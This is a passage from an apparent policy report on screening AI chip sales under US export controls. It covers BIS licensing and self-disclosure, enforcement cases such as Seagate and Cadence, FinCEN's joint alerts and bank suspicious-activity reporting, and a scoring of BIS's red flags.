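| Apply for a license | The facts suggest that the sale needs one, or the firm cannot resolve an important doubt | Delay, and possibly conditions on the sale |
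| Ask for an advisory opinion | The facts are clear but the rule is not | Delay, and an answer that covers only the facts the firm described |

A license is the safest way to go ahead if the firm tells BIS about the red flag. BIS prohibits applicants from concealing or misrepresenting important facts, so a license would not protect a firm that left the Hong Kong investor out of its application. A license may also come with demanding conditions. For the less powerful chips that BIS began considering for China in January 2026, it caps total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the amount that customers have received for use in the United States.

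The regulations give the government 90 days to decide on a license application or refer it to the president, but that period pauses in some circumstances, such as when BIS is waiting for information from the applicant. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, surveyed exporters about their recent experience with licensing. Because CSIS distributed the survey through three technology trade associations whose members want faster licensing, and received 31 substantive responses, the results are better evidence of what exporters complain about than of how long a typical application takes.

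An advisory opinion from BIS is useful for questions about what the law means, such as whether a Philippine company with one owner in Hong Kong has an "ultimate parent" there. BIS cannot use an opinion to tell a firm whether its customer is lying. The regulations set a target of 30 days for an answer.

BIS also invites firms that are unsure whether they have found a red flag to phone its enforcement or exporter services office. The help they get may be limited. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* mentions reports that BIS told its licensing staff not to discuss cases informally with applicants. It adds that BIS's budget request would pay for nearly 300 new enforcement agents but does not mention the licensing backlog or better guidance for businesses. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, likewise describes the Commerce Department as emphasizing enforcement and engaging less with industry.

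If BIS becomes harder to reach, more firms will have to choose between refusing a customer they could lawfully serve and shipping on their own judgment. Waiting for a license is easier for a large chip maker than for a small distributor, which may lose the order to a competitor that checked the customer less carefully.

### What a firm may or must tell the government

A firm that refuses a suspicious order before doing anything unlawful has no violation to disclose, but it can send BIS a tip through a confidential online form. The form does not generate a reply, so a seller should not treat silence after a tip as approval to ship. A tip is still worth sending, because a buyer that one server maker has turned away can approach another the next day, and only the government can connect the two orders. BIS said in 2023 that a tip leading to an enforcement action could also earn the firm credit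 if BIS later brought a case against it.

A firm that thinks it has itself broken the rules can make a voluntary self-disclosure. It sends BIS's enforcement office a short initial notice and, if the violation is significant, a full account within 180 days. The firm gets credit only if the notice arrives before the government has learned of the violation and begun an inquiry.

Disclosure can halve the starting point for a civil penalty. BIS's guidelines, as revised in September 2024, also distinguish between ordinary violations and "egregious" ones, for which BIS looks at factors such as willfulness, recklessness and harm to national security. Suppose the Philippine order was worth $100 million and counted as one violation. The highest base penalties would be:

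| | Firm discloses the violation | Firm does not disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary violation | $50 million | $100 million |
| Egregious violation | $100 million | $200 million |

BIS then adjusts the figure for the circumstances of the case. A reckless seller that reports its own violation starts from the same maximum as an ordinary violator that does not. Ignoring a red flag could move a firm from the first row to the second, while a record of a serious inquiry would help keep it in the first.

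Disclosure to BIS is voluntary, but BIS treats a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor. Disclosure does not prevent criminal prosecution. A person who willfully violates the EAR can face up to 20 years in prison, and the Justice Department runs a separate disclosure program for such cases. A firm that learns of a past violation also generally needs BIS's permission before it repairs or services the equipment, because General Prohibition Ten still applies.

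The EAR impose no general duty to report a red flag, so a server maker that refuses a suspicious buyer in the Philippines does not have to tell anyone. The November 2026 rule does require reports for some exempt sales. In the five countries for which the rule added a license requirement, BIS exempts chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, subject to certain reporting requirements. Morrison Foerster explains that the exporter, reexporter or transferor must do the reporting. A server maker that supplies an American cloud company's data center in Malaysia must therefore report the sale to use the exemption, however trustworthy the customer is.

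Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies have a harder choice, because to get a license by the February 2027 deadline, they have to tell BIS about a service that it may believe was already unlawful. They should ask a lawyer whether to submit a self-disclosure with the application.

### Legal protection for reporting and refusing

Federal law protects a bank from being sued by a customer over a suspicious activity report. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind the EAR, has no comparable protection for chip sellers or cloud providers. The safe harbor BIS proposed in 2004 would have protected firms from action by BIS but not from lawsuits by their customers.

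A chip seller that sends BIS an honest tip is unlikely to lose a lawsuit over it. US courts generally give some protection to good-faith reports to law enforcement, though the extent varies by state. The greater risk comes from the information the firm discloses. A confidentiality clause may cover the customer's designs or business plans, and the Stored Communications Act restricts what a cloud provider can disclose voluntarily. Reporting that a reseller would not name its end users is much less risky than sending six months of login records.

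Firms also have no special immunity for refusing a customer, but they seldom need it before signing a contract, because a US company can usually choose its customers. Refusing after signing may breach the contract, so the contract should let the firm suspend or cancel if it cannot resolve an export-control concern. BIS's advice to refrain from a doubtful transaction would help the firm argue that it acted reasonably, but a court would look first at the contract.

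A firm can face legal trouble if it refuses customers too broadly. US civil rights law forbids racial discrimination in making contracts, including discrimination based on ancestry, so a distributor should not reject a buyer because its founder has a Chinese name. Competing sellers that agree to boycott a customer could face an antitrust claim. Under China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, a Chinese company can sue firms that help carry out foreign measures China considers discriminatory. A multinational firm with assets in China may therefore face legal risks whether it accepts or refuses the customer.

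### Cases in which companies missed or ignored the signs

BIS's largest penalty in a case of this kind followed a dispute over a product, not doubts about the customer's identity. The seller was Seagate, which makes hard drives, and the customer was Huawei, which had been on the Entity List since 2019. In August 2020, BIS extended the restrictions on Huawei to more foreign-made goods that depended on US technology. Seagate's two main competitors stopped supplying Huawei, but Seagate continued. By September 2021, it had shipped Huawei more than 7.4 million drives, worth about $1.1 billion.

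According to the charging letter that accompanied BIS's April 2023 order, Seagate had considered only the last stage of its manufacturing process when it decided that the new rule did not apply. Seagate agreed to pay $300 million and undergo audits. BIS also imposed a five-year export ban but suspended it on the condition that Seagate comply with the settlement.

No published list of red flags mentions competitors leaving a market, but a company that becomes the only remaining supplier to a listed customer should ask why the others left. An advisory opinion could have resolved Seagate's problem, because Seagate had the facts about the factory and only the meaning of the rule was in doubt.

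In February 2015, the US government put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List because of its work on supercomputers believed to support nuclear weapons research. Cadence Design Systems, which sells tools for designing chips, continued to supply the university under the alias Central South CAD Center. According to the Justice Department's July 2025 announcement of the company's plea agreement, Cadence's head of sales in China emailed colleagues a few months after the listing and told them to use the alias in English and the university's real name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". Some employees hid the customer's identity from the compliance staff.

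Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy and pay more than $140 million in combined criminal and civil penalties. Screening the alias against the Entity List would have found no match, but the salespeople already had the information that mattered. The email closely resembles BIS's example of self-blinding.

The 2026 settlements show that a firm can pay a penalty without any such plot. Edwards (2026) observes in *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* that BIS is pursuing misreadings of the law and poor recordkeeping as well as obvious evasion. In January, BIS fined the German engineering company Exyte $1.5 million after its Shanghai affiliate admitted causing the illegal transfer of about $2.8 million in semiconductor items, according to Crowell & Moring's *Export Control Compliance*. The goods went from distributors in China to a customer there. BIS said the affiliate "did not appreciate"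 that this needed a license, according to the risk-data company Kharon.

A data center operator could easily make the same mistake about in-country transfers when it takes on a new customer.

Coastal, a maker of semiconductor equipment, sold goods to two branches of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. The sales needed a license because of who the buyers were, though the same goods would not have needed one for most other customers. Kharon quotes BIS as saying that Coastal had no formal export compliance procedures at the time, and that an executive said the company had not known the sales were prohibited. BIS imposed a $1.7 million penalty but suspended it for a year because Coastal had limited ability to pay, according to Mondaq's *BIS Settles With Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer*. Coastal's compliance staff must also complete training within six months.

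Neither 2026 case involved AI chips or servers, so they are only indirect evidence of how BIS would treat a chip seller that had made some checks but not enough. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* predicts that enforcement will increase as BIS licenses more chip exports, because the government will want to stop buyers from bypassing the licensing system. The criminal cases over smuggled AI chips mostly concern people accused of arranging the diversion, not sellers accused of overlooking it.

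### What the Senate found at four chipmakers

Enforcement cases involve only the companies that BIS has caught. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations looked at more ordinary practice in a September 2024 staff report, *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine*. The report examined how AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments responded when their parts were found in Russian weapons.

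The staff found that the companies did too little to check whether their distributors complied with export controls, and that some had rarely or never audited them for compliance. The companies also tended to depend on outsiders, such as governments and journalists, to tell them where their parts had ended up. The staff wanted them to audit distributors regularly and do more to trace diverted parts themselves. In a second report that December, the subcommittee criticized BIS for relying heavily on companies to police themselves while lacking the resources to check that they did.

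Many of the chipmakers' parts were cheap, common and had been resold several times, and a company that sells billions of such parts cannot investigate every buyer. An AI server, by contrast, costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, has a serial number and often comes with a support contract. If a server maker learned that one of its machines was in China, it could identify the original buyer within minutes and hold that buyer's other orders, so it would have much less excuse for waiting until a journalist called.

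### How the process fails

The most dangerous mistake is to let salespeople clear their own flags. They know the customer best, but they may earn a commission on the order. An auditor would look for files in which the same person raised and closed a flag, flags that closed within minutes, and a rush of closures at the end of a quarter. The auditor could also compare the customer's name in the sales team's emails with the name in the compliance system. At Cadence, that comparison could have revealed the university behind the alias. A small reseller with only sales staff can pay an outside lawyer or consultant to review the serious flags.

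Some firms ask good questions but don't record their reasoning. A file might contain a lease, a share register and the word "cleared", but nothing to show whether the reviewer read the register or noticed that it ended with a shell company. Auditors can spot this by picking closed flags at random and asking a colleague who was not involved to explain each decision from the file alone. Identical explanations in dozens of files are also a bad sign, as are explanations written after the servers shipped.

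Other firms avoid investigating red flags by refusing everyone from a region. An auditor would see refusal rates near 100% for some countries and no record that the firm asked those customers any questions. This policy turns away lawful customers, and a provider that refuses everyone in China may still accept a Chinese company's subsidiary in Dubai.

Red-flag checks can also go out of date. A firm may check a customer thoroughly when it opens the account but never again, even after the customer changes owners or rents ten times as many servers. The auditor would compare the date of the last ownership check with the dates of later orders, and see whether anything in the system forces a new review. For a cloud provider, a sensible trigger is any request that would bring its total for companies from countries of concern close to 12 million TPP. Changes in the law, such as the possible return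 of BIS's ownership rule in January 2027, should also trigger a review.

An auditor can test the whole process by sending the firm a fake order with a few red flags, such as a freight forwarder listed as the final destination and a parent company the buyer will not name. If a salesperson corrects the address and forwards the order to the warehouse, the firm learns before BIS does that its process isn't working.

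## How banks use financial-crime typologies, and with what results

A firm can test its own red-flag process with a fake order, but testing whether published red flags work across an industry takes much more data. Banking has the longest record. Since 1987, US regulators have required banks to have programs for complying with the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. Banks and other financial institutions now file more than four million suspicious activity reports a year, some on schemes the government had already described to them.

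### The joint alerts on export controls

The process usually starts when investigators see the same scheme in several cases. FinCEN then issues an alert that describes the scheme, lists red flags and gives banks a search term. Banks adjust their monitoring and include the term when they report what they find, so that agencies can find those reports among the millions in FinCEN's database.

FinCEN and BIS have issued three joint notices of this kind on export controls.

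| Date | Subject | Search term | Sample red flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 28, 2022 | Russia and Belarus | FIN-2022-RUSSIABIS | A shipment or payment planned for Russia or Belarus now goes to another country or company |
| May 19, 2023 | Russian purchases through third countries | FIN-2022-RUSSIABIS | A trading company formed after the February 2022 invasion deals in goods that Russia's military needs; an older customer suddenly buys much more of them |
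| November 6, 2023 | The rest of the world | FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT | A customer pays far more than the market price; a letter of credit names the issuing bank as the recipient of the goods |

BIS reused the idea behind the May 2023 flags two years later in its list for AI chips, replacing the date of the invasion with October 2022, when the chip controls began.

The third document, FinCEN and BIS's *FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce’s Bureau of Industry and Security* (2023), lists 13 red flags. Several also appear on BIS's lists for sellers, such as a logistics company named as the final recipient or a phone number from the wrong country. Others depend on payment information, such as a last-minute change that routes a payment away from a country of concern. The agencies told banks to consider all the circumstances because no single flag necessarily indicates a crime.

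They also asked banks to read the descriptions of goods in trade documents and named AI chips and graphics processing units among the technologies to look for. Banks therefore had official advice to watch for AI chip payments 18 months before BIS published its list for chip sellers.

### A chip payment that becomes a report

Suppose the Philippine company that ordered 2,000 GPUs pays its deposit from the account of an unrelated trading company in Hong Kong. The server maker's bank uses software to check each payment against a set of rules. After the November 2023 notice, the bank added a rule for payments to electronics exporters from places that goods often pass through on their way to other countries. The deposit matches that rule, so the software sends it to an analyst.

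The analyst finds that the trading company has no website and asks the server maker for the invoice, which lists a buyer in Manila. The analyst now has two red flags from the notice, and it is also odd that the buyer isn't the one paying.

A bank generally has to report a transaction of $5,000 or more if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that someone is using the bank for a crime, including export-control evasion. That is a much lower standard than knowledge under the EAR, which requires awareness of a high probability. The law firm Steptoe's *New Joint Alert Puts Export Compliance Focus on Financial Institutions* points out that activity can be suspicious enough to report even if there was no export violation. The bank usually has 30 days to file. It includes the search term in both the field for notes to FinCEN and its account of what happened, and it keeps the supporting documents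 for five years.

A BIS agent who searches for the term can check the Hong Kong company against BIS's own records. If the company also paid for servers that later turned up in China, the agent has a lead that neither the bank nor the server maker could have found alone.

The bank is not allowed to tell the server maker that the report exists, but it can discuss the facts behind it. Bank regulators and FinCEN confirmed in September 2026 that a bank may ask a customer about the purpose of a payment or the source of the money, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). A server maker whose bank asks such questions about an order has good reason to check the buyer again.

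### What the Russia alerts produced

FinCEN analyzed the first results in *Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data*, published in September 2023. The analysis covers 333 reports that mentioned the two Russia alerts between June 28, 2022 and July 12, 2023. The reports described almost $1 billion in suspicious activity, and banks and similar deposit-taking institutions filed 96% of them.

The reports named 1,795 people and companies, more than five per report on average. Where FinCEN had an address, the most common country was the United States, with 976 mentions, followed by Russia with 322, China with 130 and Hong Kong with 126. Most of the companies potentially involved in evasion had links to the electronics industry.

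In one report, a US maker of parts for moving fluids received payments from Russia until October 2022, then began receiving payments from a company in Central Asia that same month. The bank could see that one customer had replaced another without knowing exactly what the parts were. In other cases, banks used invoices and shipping documents, or researched the companies online.

BIS used the reports to open new investigations and support existing ones. According to FinCEN, this led to seizures of unauthorized exports and helped BIS use the Entity List against organizations evading the controls.

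This is good evidence that the alerts produced usable leads, but it is hard to tell how many. FinCEN did not publish the number of reports that led to an investigation or a seizure. Some of the 333 reports might have been filed without the alerts, since banks already had to report suspicious payments. Other relevant reports may have left out the search term. The $1 billion total is also generous, because it can include payments that never went through and reports that update earlier ones.

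The number of reports is also small. FinCEN counted about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023, so roughly one in 14,000 used the Russia term. Morrison Foerster describes a FinCEN analysis of 33,904 reports linked to online investment scams between September 2023 and December 2025, or about 1,200 a month, compared with 27 a month for the Russia alerts. The scams are probably more common, but banks also hear about them from victims, which doesn't happen when a chip reaches China.

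### BIS's advice to banks

The joint alerts deal mainly with what banks should report. In October 2024, BIS issued separate guidance on how banks can avoid violating the EAR themselves. General Prohibition Ten covers financing, so a bank that funds a shipment knowing it involves a violation itself breaks the law. A red flag can therefore be both a reason to file a report and evidence of what the bank knew.

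BIS recommended that banks screen customers against its lists when they open an account and regularly afterwards. It advised them to review payments for red flags after they go through, rather than checking every one beforehand, and to resolve any red flag before handling more business with the same parties. BIS asked for real-time screening only for certain listed parties, such as those it has barred from exporting and some military-intelligence organizations, and mainly on cross-border payments.

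Asking banks to review payments afterwards is realistic, because a large bank may process millions of payments a day and often cannot tell what a payment is for. But such reviews work best against repeat buyers, because a shell company that buys one large shipment of servers and then closes its account will be gone before the review.

### The missing alert on AI chips

FinCEN has not issued a search term for AI chips. Its list of terms, updated in July 2026, has seven entries from that year, on subjects including student aid fraud, fuel smuggling and human trafficking around the soccer World Cup (FinCEN, 2026). Some FinCEN advisories have no search term, so the list isn't a complete record of its advice, but FinCEN seems not to have issued an alert specifically about AI chips in 2025 or 2026.

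The closest FinCEN alert, from May 2026, covers Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Willkie's *FinCEN warns financial institutions of the risk of supporting IRGC procurement networks* (2026) describes the alert's red flags for oil smuggling and its account of how the Guard Corps uses shell companies. Chinese chip buyers might also use shell companies, but they aren't smuggling oil, so most of the alert's details would not help a bank find them.

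A bank can still report a suspicious chip payment under the global term from November 2023, but that term also covers hypersonic technology, quantum computers and much else. An agent who wants only the chip cases has to search the text of the reports for words such as "GPU", and will miss those in which the bank never learned what the goods were. A separate term for AI chips would make the reports easier to find and count, and would also remind banks to look for such payments.

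### The Financial Action Task Force

Diverted chips and the money for them often move through several countries, so US banks see only some of the payments. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, sets the international standards for fighting money laundering. It also collects cases from governments, publishes typologies based on them, and evaluates how well each country follows its standards. It can put countries with serious weaknesses on its public "grey list".

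In June 2025, FATF published *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes*. Proliferation financing means raising or moving money for weapons of mass destruction. The report describes four main methods:

- using intermediaries to buy goods or move money
- hiding who really owns a company
- using cryptocurrency and other new technology
- exploiting shipping, for instance by falsifying documents

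Chip smugglers could use any of them, and the first two are the problems in the Philippine example.

FATF also reported that only 16% of the countries assessed were highly or substantially effective at carrying out the UN's financial sanctions on proliferation. This suggests that publishing standards and typologies is not enough, although the figure doesn't show whether the countries would have done worse without them.

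FATF's standards are of limited help with AI chips because they require countries to enforce UN sanctions, and the US chip controls are not UN sanctions. A bank in Hong Kong can follow every FATF standard and still have no duty to report a customer that is breaking a US export rule.

### How many reports anyone uses

Several studies have tried to measure how often published red flags lead banks to file reports that nobody reads, which wastes the banks' work.

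The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large US banks, surveyed 19 institutions for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017, these institutions reviewed about 16 million alerts from their monitoring systems and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. If that share held for all 19, about one alert in 600 would have led to a call or a request for documents. The 4% figure probably understates how often reports are used, because the group wants lighter rules and an investigator can use a report without contacting the bank.

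Europol, the EU's police agency, found in *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) that authorities in the EU investigated only about 10% of suspicious transaction reports further, a share that had barely changed since 2006.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies for a 2020 report. It estimated that 72% of the agencies' investigators, analysts and prosecutors had used bank reports in their work between 2015 and 2018. In 2024, the GAO found that law enforcement had accessed only about 5% of the reports that banks filed on large cash transactions over the previous decade. Banks file these reports whether or not they suspect anything, so the share accessed is likely higher for suspicious activity reports.

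These findings are compatible because most investigators can find some of the reports useful even if most reports go unopened.

Law enforcement agencies reply that a report no one has opened may still help later. An investigator who gets a new name can search years of reports for it and find an address or a business partner. This could plausibly help with chip diversion too, since a single payment from Hong Kong that means little in 2026 may matter in 2028 if the same company appears in a smuggling case. The Russia reports included payments going back to April 2016, long before the alerts.

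The weakness of this argument is that it could justify keeping any report at all. Judging it would require good figures on how often an old report makes a difference to a case, and the government has not kept them. In 2020, Congress ordered the Justice Department to report each year on how it uses the data, but GAO found in 2022 that the department's first report lacked the required statistics.

### Crying wolf

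Banks have a good reason to file reports they expect nobody to use. The economist Előd Takáts explained it in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), using a mathematical model in which a bank monitors transactions and a government investigates the ones the bank reports. The bank cannot be sure which transactions are criminal. The government can fine it for not reporting a transaction that turns out to be criminal, but not for reporting an innocent one.

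A simplified version shows how the incentive works. Suppose the bank thinks that a payment has a probability *p* of being criminal. If the bank stays silent about a criminal payment, the government finds out with probability *d* and imposes a fine *F*. Writing a report costs *c*. The bank saves money by reporting whenever

*p* × *d* × *F* > *c*, or *p* > *c* ÷ (*d* × *F*)

If a report costs $500 and a bank that fails to report a criminal payment has a 5% chance of being caught and fined $1 million, the bank reports any payment with more than a 1% chance of being criminal. If the fine rises to $100 million, it reports anything above 0.01%. Software that reduces the cost of writing reports also lowers this threshold.

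The government can investigate only so many cases, and the more weak reports it receives, the harder it is to pick out the strong ones. If a bank reported every payment, the government couldn't tell which ones the bank found suspicious, and would be no better off than if the bank had reported none. Takáts therefore recommended smaller fines and even charging banks a fee for each report, so that they would have a reason to leave out the weak ones.

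As evidence, Takáts pointed to the United States after 2001, when fines and reports increased but money-laundering prosecutions fell. That fits the model, but prosecutions could have fallen for other reasons, such as the government moving investigators to terrorism cases after the September 11 attacks. The theory is more convincing about banks' incentive to file weak reports than about how much harm those reports cause. Searching a large database has become easier, so an extra weak report may take less of investigators' time than it once did.

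### Customers whom banks drop

A bank can also avoid the risk of a fine by closing a customer's account, or by refusing a whole class of customers. Regulators call this de-risking. It has affected customers such as charities that work in war zones and companies that send migrants' money home.

Drug money makes banks cautious along the US border with Mexico. A 2018 GAO report, based on a survey of banks, estimated that 80% of banks in the region (plus or minus 11 percentage points) had limited or refused accounts for some high-risk customers because those customers drew heavier oversight. GAO also compared counties and found that those with a higher risk of money laundering were more likely to lose bank branches, though so were counties with younger or richer residents.

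Whole countries can lose services too. In *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (2016), Collin, Cook and Soramäki examined international payment messages and found that countries on FATF's grey list received up to 7–10% fewer payments from abroad, with no change in the number they sent. In *On the Global Retreat of Correspondent Banks* (2020), Rice, von Peter and Boar, who worked with the Bank for International Settlements, found that the number of banks providing cross-border payment services to other banks fell by about 20% between 2011 and 2018. The decline was greater in countries with weak governance and poor controls on illicit money.

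None of these studies isolates the effect of a red-flag list. Banks drop customers for several reasons at once, and a small account that needs constant checking may lose the bank money. Still, the studies suggest that chip sellers might also turn away small customers. Few banks would lose much by refusing a money-transfer shop, and a large server maker may likewise think it has little to lose by refusing a start-up in Manila.

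US agencies have asked banks not to react this way. *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), from the bank regulators OCC, FDIC and NCUA, refers to their earlier advice to manage the risk of individual customers instead of refusing whole categories. It also cites an official clarification from January 2021 that the Bank Secrecy Act rules do not require a bank to close an account it has reported, however many reports it files. A bank may still close the account because it is worried about its next inspection.

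### The 2026 proposals

In April 2026, FinCEN proposed a broad reform of anti-money-laundering programs, and the three bank regulators proposed matching rules. Morrison Foerster reports that the Federal Reserve joined them in July. All the rules were still proposals in late October.

FinCEN's proposed changes are meant to produce fewer useless reports and more useful ones. Its summary of the changes says that programs should give law enforcement "the most highly useful information about the most serious threats" (FinCEN, 2026). The full proposal (FinCEN, 2026) builds on a 2020 law in which Congress asked for banks to get more regular feedback on suspicious activity. JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* notes that the new proposal replaces one from July 2024.

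Banks would have to put more attention and resources into higher-risk customers and activities than into lower-risk ones. They would also have to take account of the government's published priorities when they assess their risks. The regulators would still leave most choices to the banks because they believe a bank understands its own customers best, an argument BIS also makes to chip sellers.

The proposals would also change when regulators act against a bank. According to the OCC, FDIC and NCUA, a bank must first establish a reasonably designed program and then carry it out. Regulators could act against any bank that fails to establish one. If a bank has established one, they would take serious action over how it carries the program out only for "significant or systemic" failures. They would also have to give FinCEN at least 30 days' notice before acting, so that FinCEN could comment on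 whether the program was effective.

In Takáts's model, this would lower the expected fine for missing a single suspicious payment, so banks would have less reason to report weak cases. According to Paul Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*, FinCEN also wants to encourage banks to provide highly useful information, for example by answering its requests about particular suspects. That would reward banks for the quality of their information instead of the number of reports they file.

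The practical effect may be modest. The law firm Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) says that the basic structure of the programs would stay the same and that it is unclear whether banks would run them very differently. Banks would still have a legal duty to report suspicious payments and could still face large fines for willful violations. In August 2026, FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, its largest penalty against a broker-dealer under the Bank Secrecy Act.

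How closely a bank watched for chip diversion would depend largely on how it judged its own risk. A bank with several server makers among its customers would have good reason to study the export-control red flags closely, while one that mostly lends to farmers could reasonably spend little time on them and might miss an occasional chip payment.

#### Less information about owners

Another change affects how much banks know about who owns a company. In August 2026, FinCEN permanently exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to it, according to Morrison Foerster. A Chinese buyer that uses a Delaware shell company will therefore not have to identify itself to FinCEN.

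In November, FinCEN proposed to stop requiring banks to identify and verify a company's owners each time the company opens another account, a requirement from which it had already given banks relief. Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026) adds that the proposal would explicitly allow banks to ask for more information about owners when that helps them manage risk. These changes may save work on ordinary customers without weakening checks on suspicious ones. But if a shell company changes hands after opening its first account, the bank has to find out some other way.

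### How a chip seller's position differs

Chip sellers have no general duty to report red flags, so BIS cannot count how often they see a particular one, the way FinCEN can by searching banks' reports for a key term. BIS might not know if 50 server makers had each refused the same buyer.

Unlike chip sellers, banks also have a legal protection against lawsuits by their customers. A separate protection lets banks share information about suspected money laundering with one another, whereas competing chip sellers that share information about customers risk breaching confidentiality clauses or antitrust law.

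Bank examiners regularly inspect how banks monitor payments. These inspections give banks a reason to keep their programs up to date even when nothing has gone wrong, though they also encourage the defensive reporting that Takáts described. A chip seller may not meet a BIS official until there is an investigation, so a weak compliance process can last for years.

Banks and sellers also have different information. A large bank sees payments among thousands of companies and can notice that three apparently unrelated buyers get their money from the same account, but it often can't tell what they bought. A seller knows what each buyer ordered and where the buyer wants the servers, but sees only its own customers.

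The most important difference may be that a bank can file a report on a red flag and still process the payment, while a chip seller that cannot resolve a red flag has to hold the order. A false positive takes a bank perhaps a few hours of work, but it may lose a seller a sale worth millions of dollars. Sellers are therefore less likely than banks to send the government too many weak reports, and more likely to explain a red flag away. They also have far fewer transactions to check. A server maker with a few hundred large orders a year can have someone read every one, which no large bank can do with its payments.

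## Judging whether an indicator is specific enough to act on

A false positive can cost a chip seller a large sale, so the seller needs red flags that mark diverters without also marking most of its lawful customers. BIS does not rank its red flags by how well they do this, but a seller can sort them with four tests:

1. Can the firm observe it? The fact has to be in an order form, a public register or the customer's answers.
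2. Would two reviewers agree? Given the same file, they should reach the same conclusion about whether the flag applies.
3. Does it separate diverters from lawful customers? Diverters should raise the flag much more often than other customers do.
4. Does it say what to do next? A good flag points to the question or document that would resolve it.

A firm can measure agreement by giving two reviewers the same 100 old files, but the percentage on which they agree can be misleading if the flag is rare. Two reviewers who each flagged 10 files at random would still agree on about 82, mostly files that neither had flagged. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. If the reviewers each flagged 10 files and agreed on 88, kappa would be (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.33, which is a poor result.

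BIS's own staff might not do much better. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) looked at how BIS specialists chose which foreign buyers to inspect for diversion to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. One specialist searched transactions from the past 12 months, while another went back up to five years. Most specialists did not say whether they used BIS's guidelines for choosing targets, and one was unfamiliar with them.

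### Scoring the eleven red flags

The ratings below are judgments, because nobody has published figures on how often diverters and lawful customers trigger each of the May 2025 red flags. "No" in the last column means that BIS gives the seller only a general instruction to inquire.

| Red flag | Can the seller observe it? | Would two reviewers agree? | Does it separate diverters from lawful customers? | Does it say what to do next? |
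|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controlled AI chips before October 2022 | Partly | Yes | Poorly | No |
| Significant increase since October 2022 | Partly | No | Poorly | No |
| Home address only, for a large order | Yes | Yes | Well | Yes |
| Little online presence, or differing websites | Yes | No | Somewhat | No |
| Unknown installation address or headquarters | Yes | Mostly | Somewhat | Yes |
| Consignee with an unrelated business | Yes | Yes | Somewhat | No |
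| Address close to a listed party's | Yes | Partly | Somewhat | No |
| End user without premises of its own | Yes | Mostly | Somewhat | No |
| Purchaser in a country that needs a license | Yes | Yes | Not a warning sign | Yes |
| Data center without enough power, cooling or space | Yes | Partly | Well | Yes |
| Cloud users possibly headquartered in China | Partly | Yes | Poorly | Partly |

Sellers can observe most of the flags but have more trouble with the wording. The website flag, for instance, is circular. BIS applies it to differences between a site's language versions "that raise red flags", so a reviewer has to decide that a difference is suspicious before the flag can apply.

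The flag for an address "similar to" a listed party's is hard to apply because hundreds of companies may share a Hong Kong office tower, and a reviewer could reasonably ignore a match or treat it as serious. BIS has sometimes removed the doubt by putting the address itself on the Entity List, as it did with eight Hong Kong addresses in June 2024.

Only the home-address flag passes all four tests, but it probably catches few serious smugglers, since anyone who can pay for hundreds of AI servers can also rent an office. The data-center flag also produces few false positives, because few lawful buyers order servers they cannot power, but a diverter with a real data center can pass the check. A flag can therefore produce very few false positives and still miss most diverters.

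#### Purchase history

Only the customer knows everything it bought before October 2022, and a dishonest one can forge invoices from other suppliers.

The government is better placed to check than a seller is, because US exporters have to file details of most commercial shipments worth more than $2,500, and BIS can search the filings. BIS could in principle tell a seller whether anyone had exported AI servers to a particular company, though the May 2025 guidance doesn't provide for this. The filings are also incomplete. A server shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in Thailand is not a US export, so it may not appear in them.

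BIS would also need better software. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, BIS specialists searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, using systems that could not select shipments by red flag.

Some researchers want BIS to collect the missing information directly. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025) describes a proposal for exporters to notify BIS when more than 100 controlled AI computers or similar items change location or owner abroad. BIS would keep the reports in a database, giving officials a record of later sales, which the original seller usually doesn't hear about. The record would depend on honest reports from the people who move the chips.

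Even a complete purchase history would not distinguish customers well, because so few chips met the control limits before October 2022. Nvidia's first was the A100, introduced in 2020, which has a total processing performance of 4,992. The main limit is 4,800, and the older V100 reaches only 2,000. A university that had run thousands of V100s since 2018 would therefore raise the same flag as a shell company that had never bought a chip.

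#### Companies founded after 2022

BIS recommends checking whether a customer was incorporated after October 2022. The controls began that month, and diverters had no need of a front company before then. But many lawful buyers are just as new, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the controls began, and the demand for computing power that followed gave entrepreneurs a good reason to start AI cloud companies.

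The equivalent date for Russia, February 2022, is a more useful indicator. Central Asia had no boom in its electronics industry that would explain why a trading company there began dealing in microchips just after the invasion of Ukraine.

A seller can make company age a more useful indicator by also checking for things that a real start-up usually has. A one-year-old cloud company with a bank loan, a dozen engineers and signed customer contracts looks quite different from one of the same age with none of these.

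#### A license-required country

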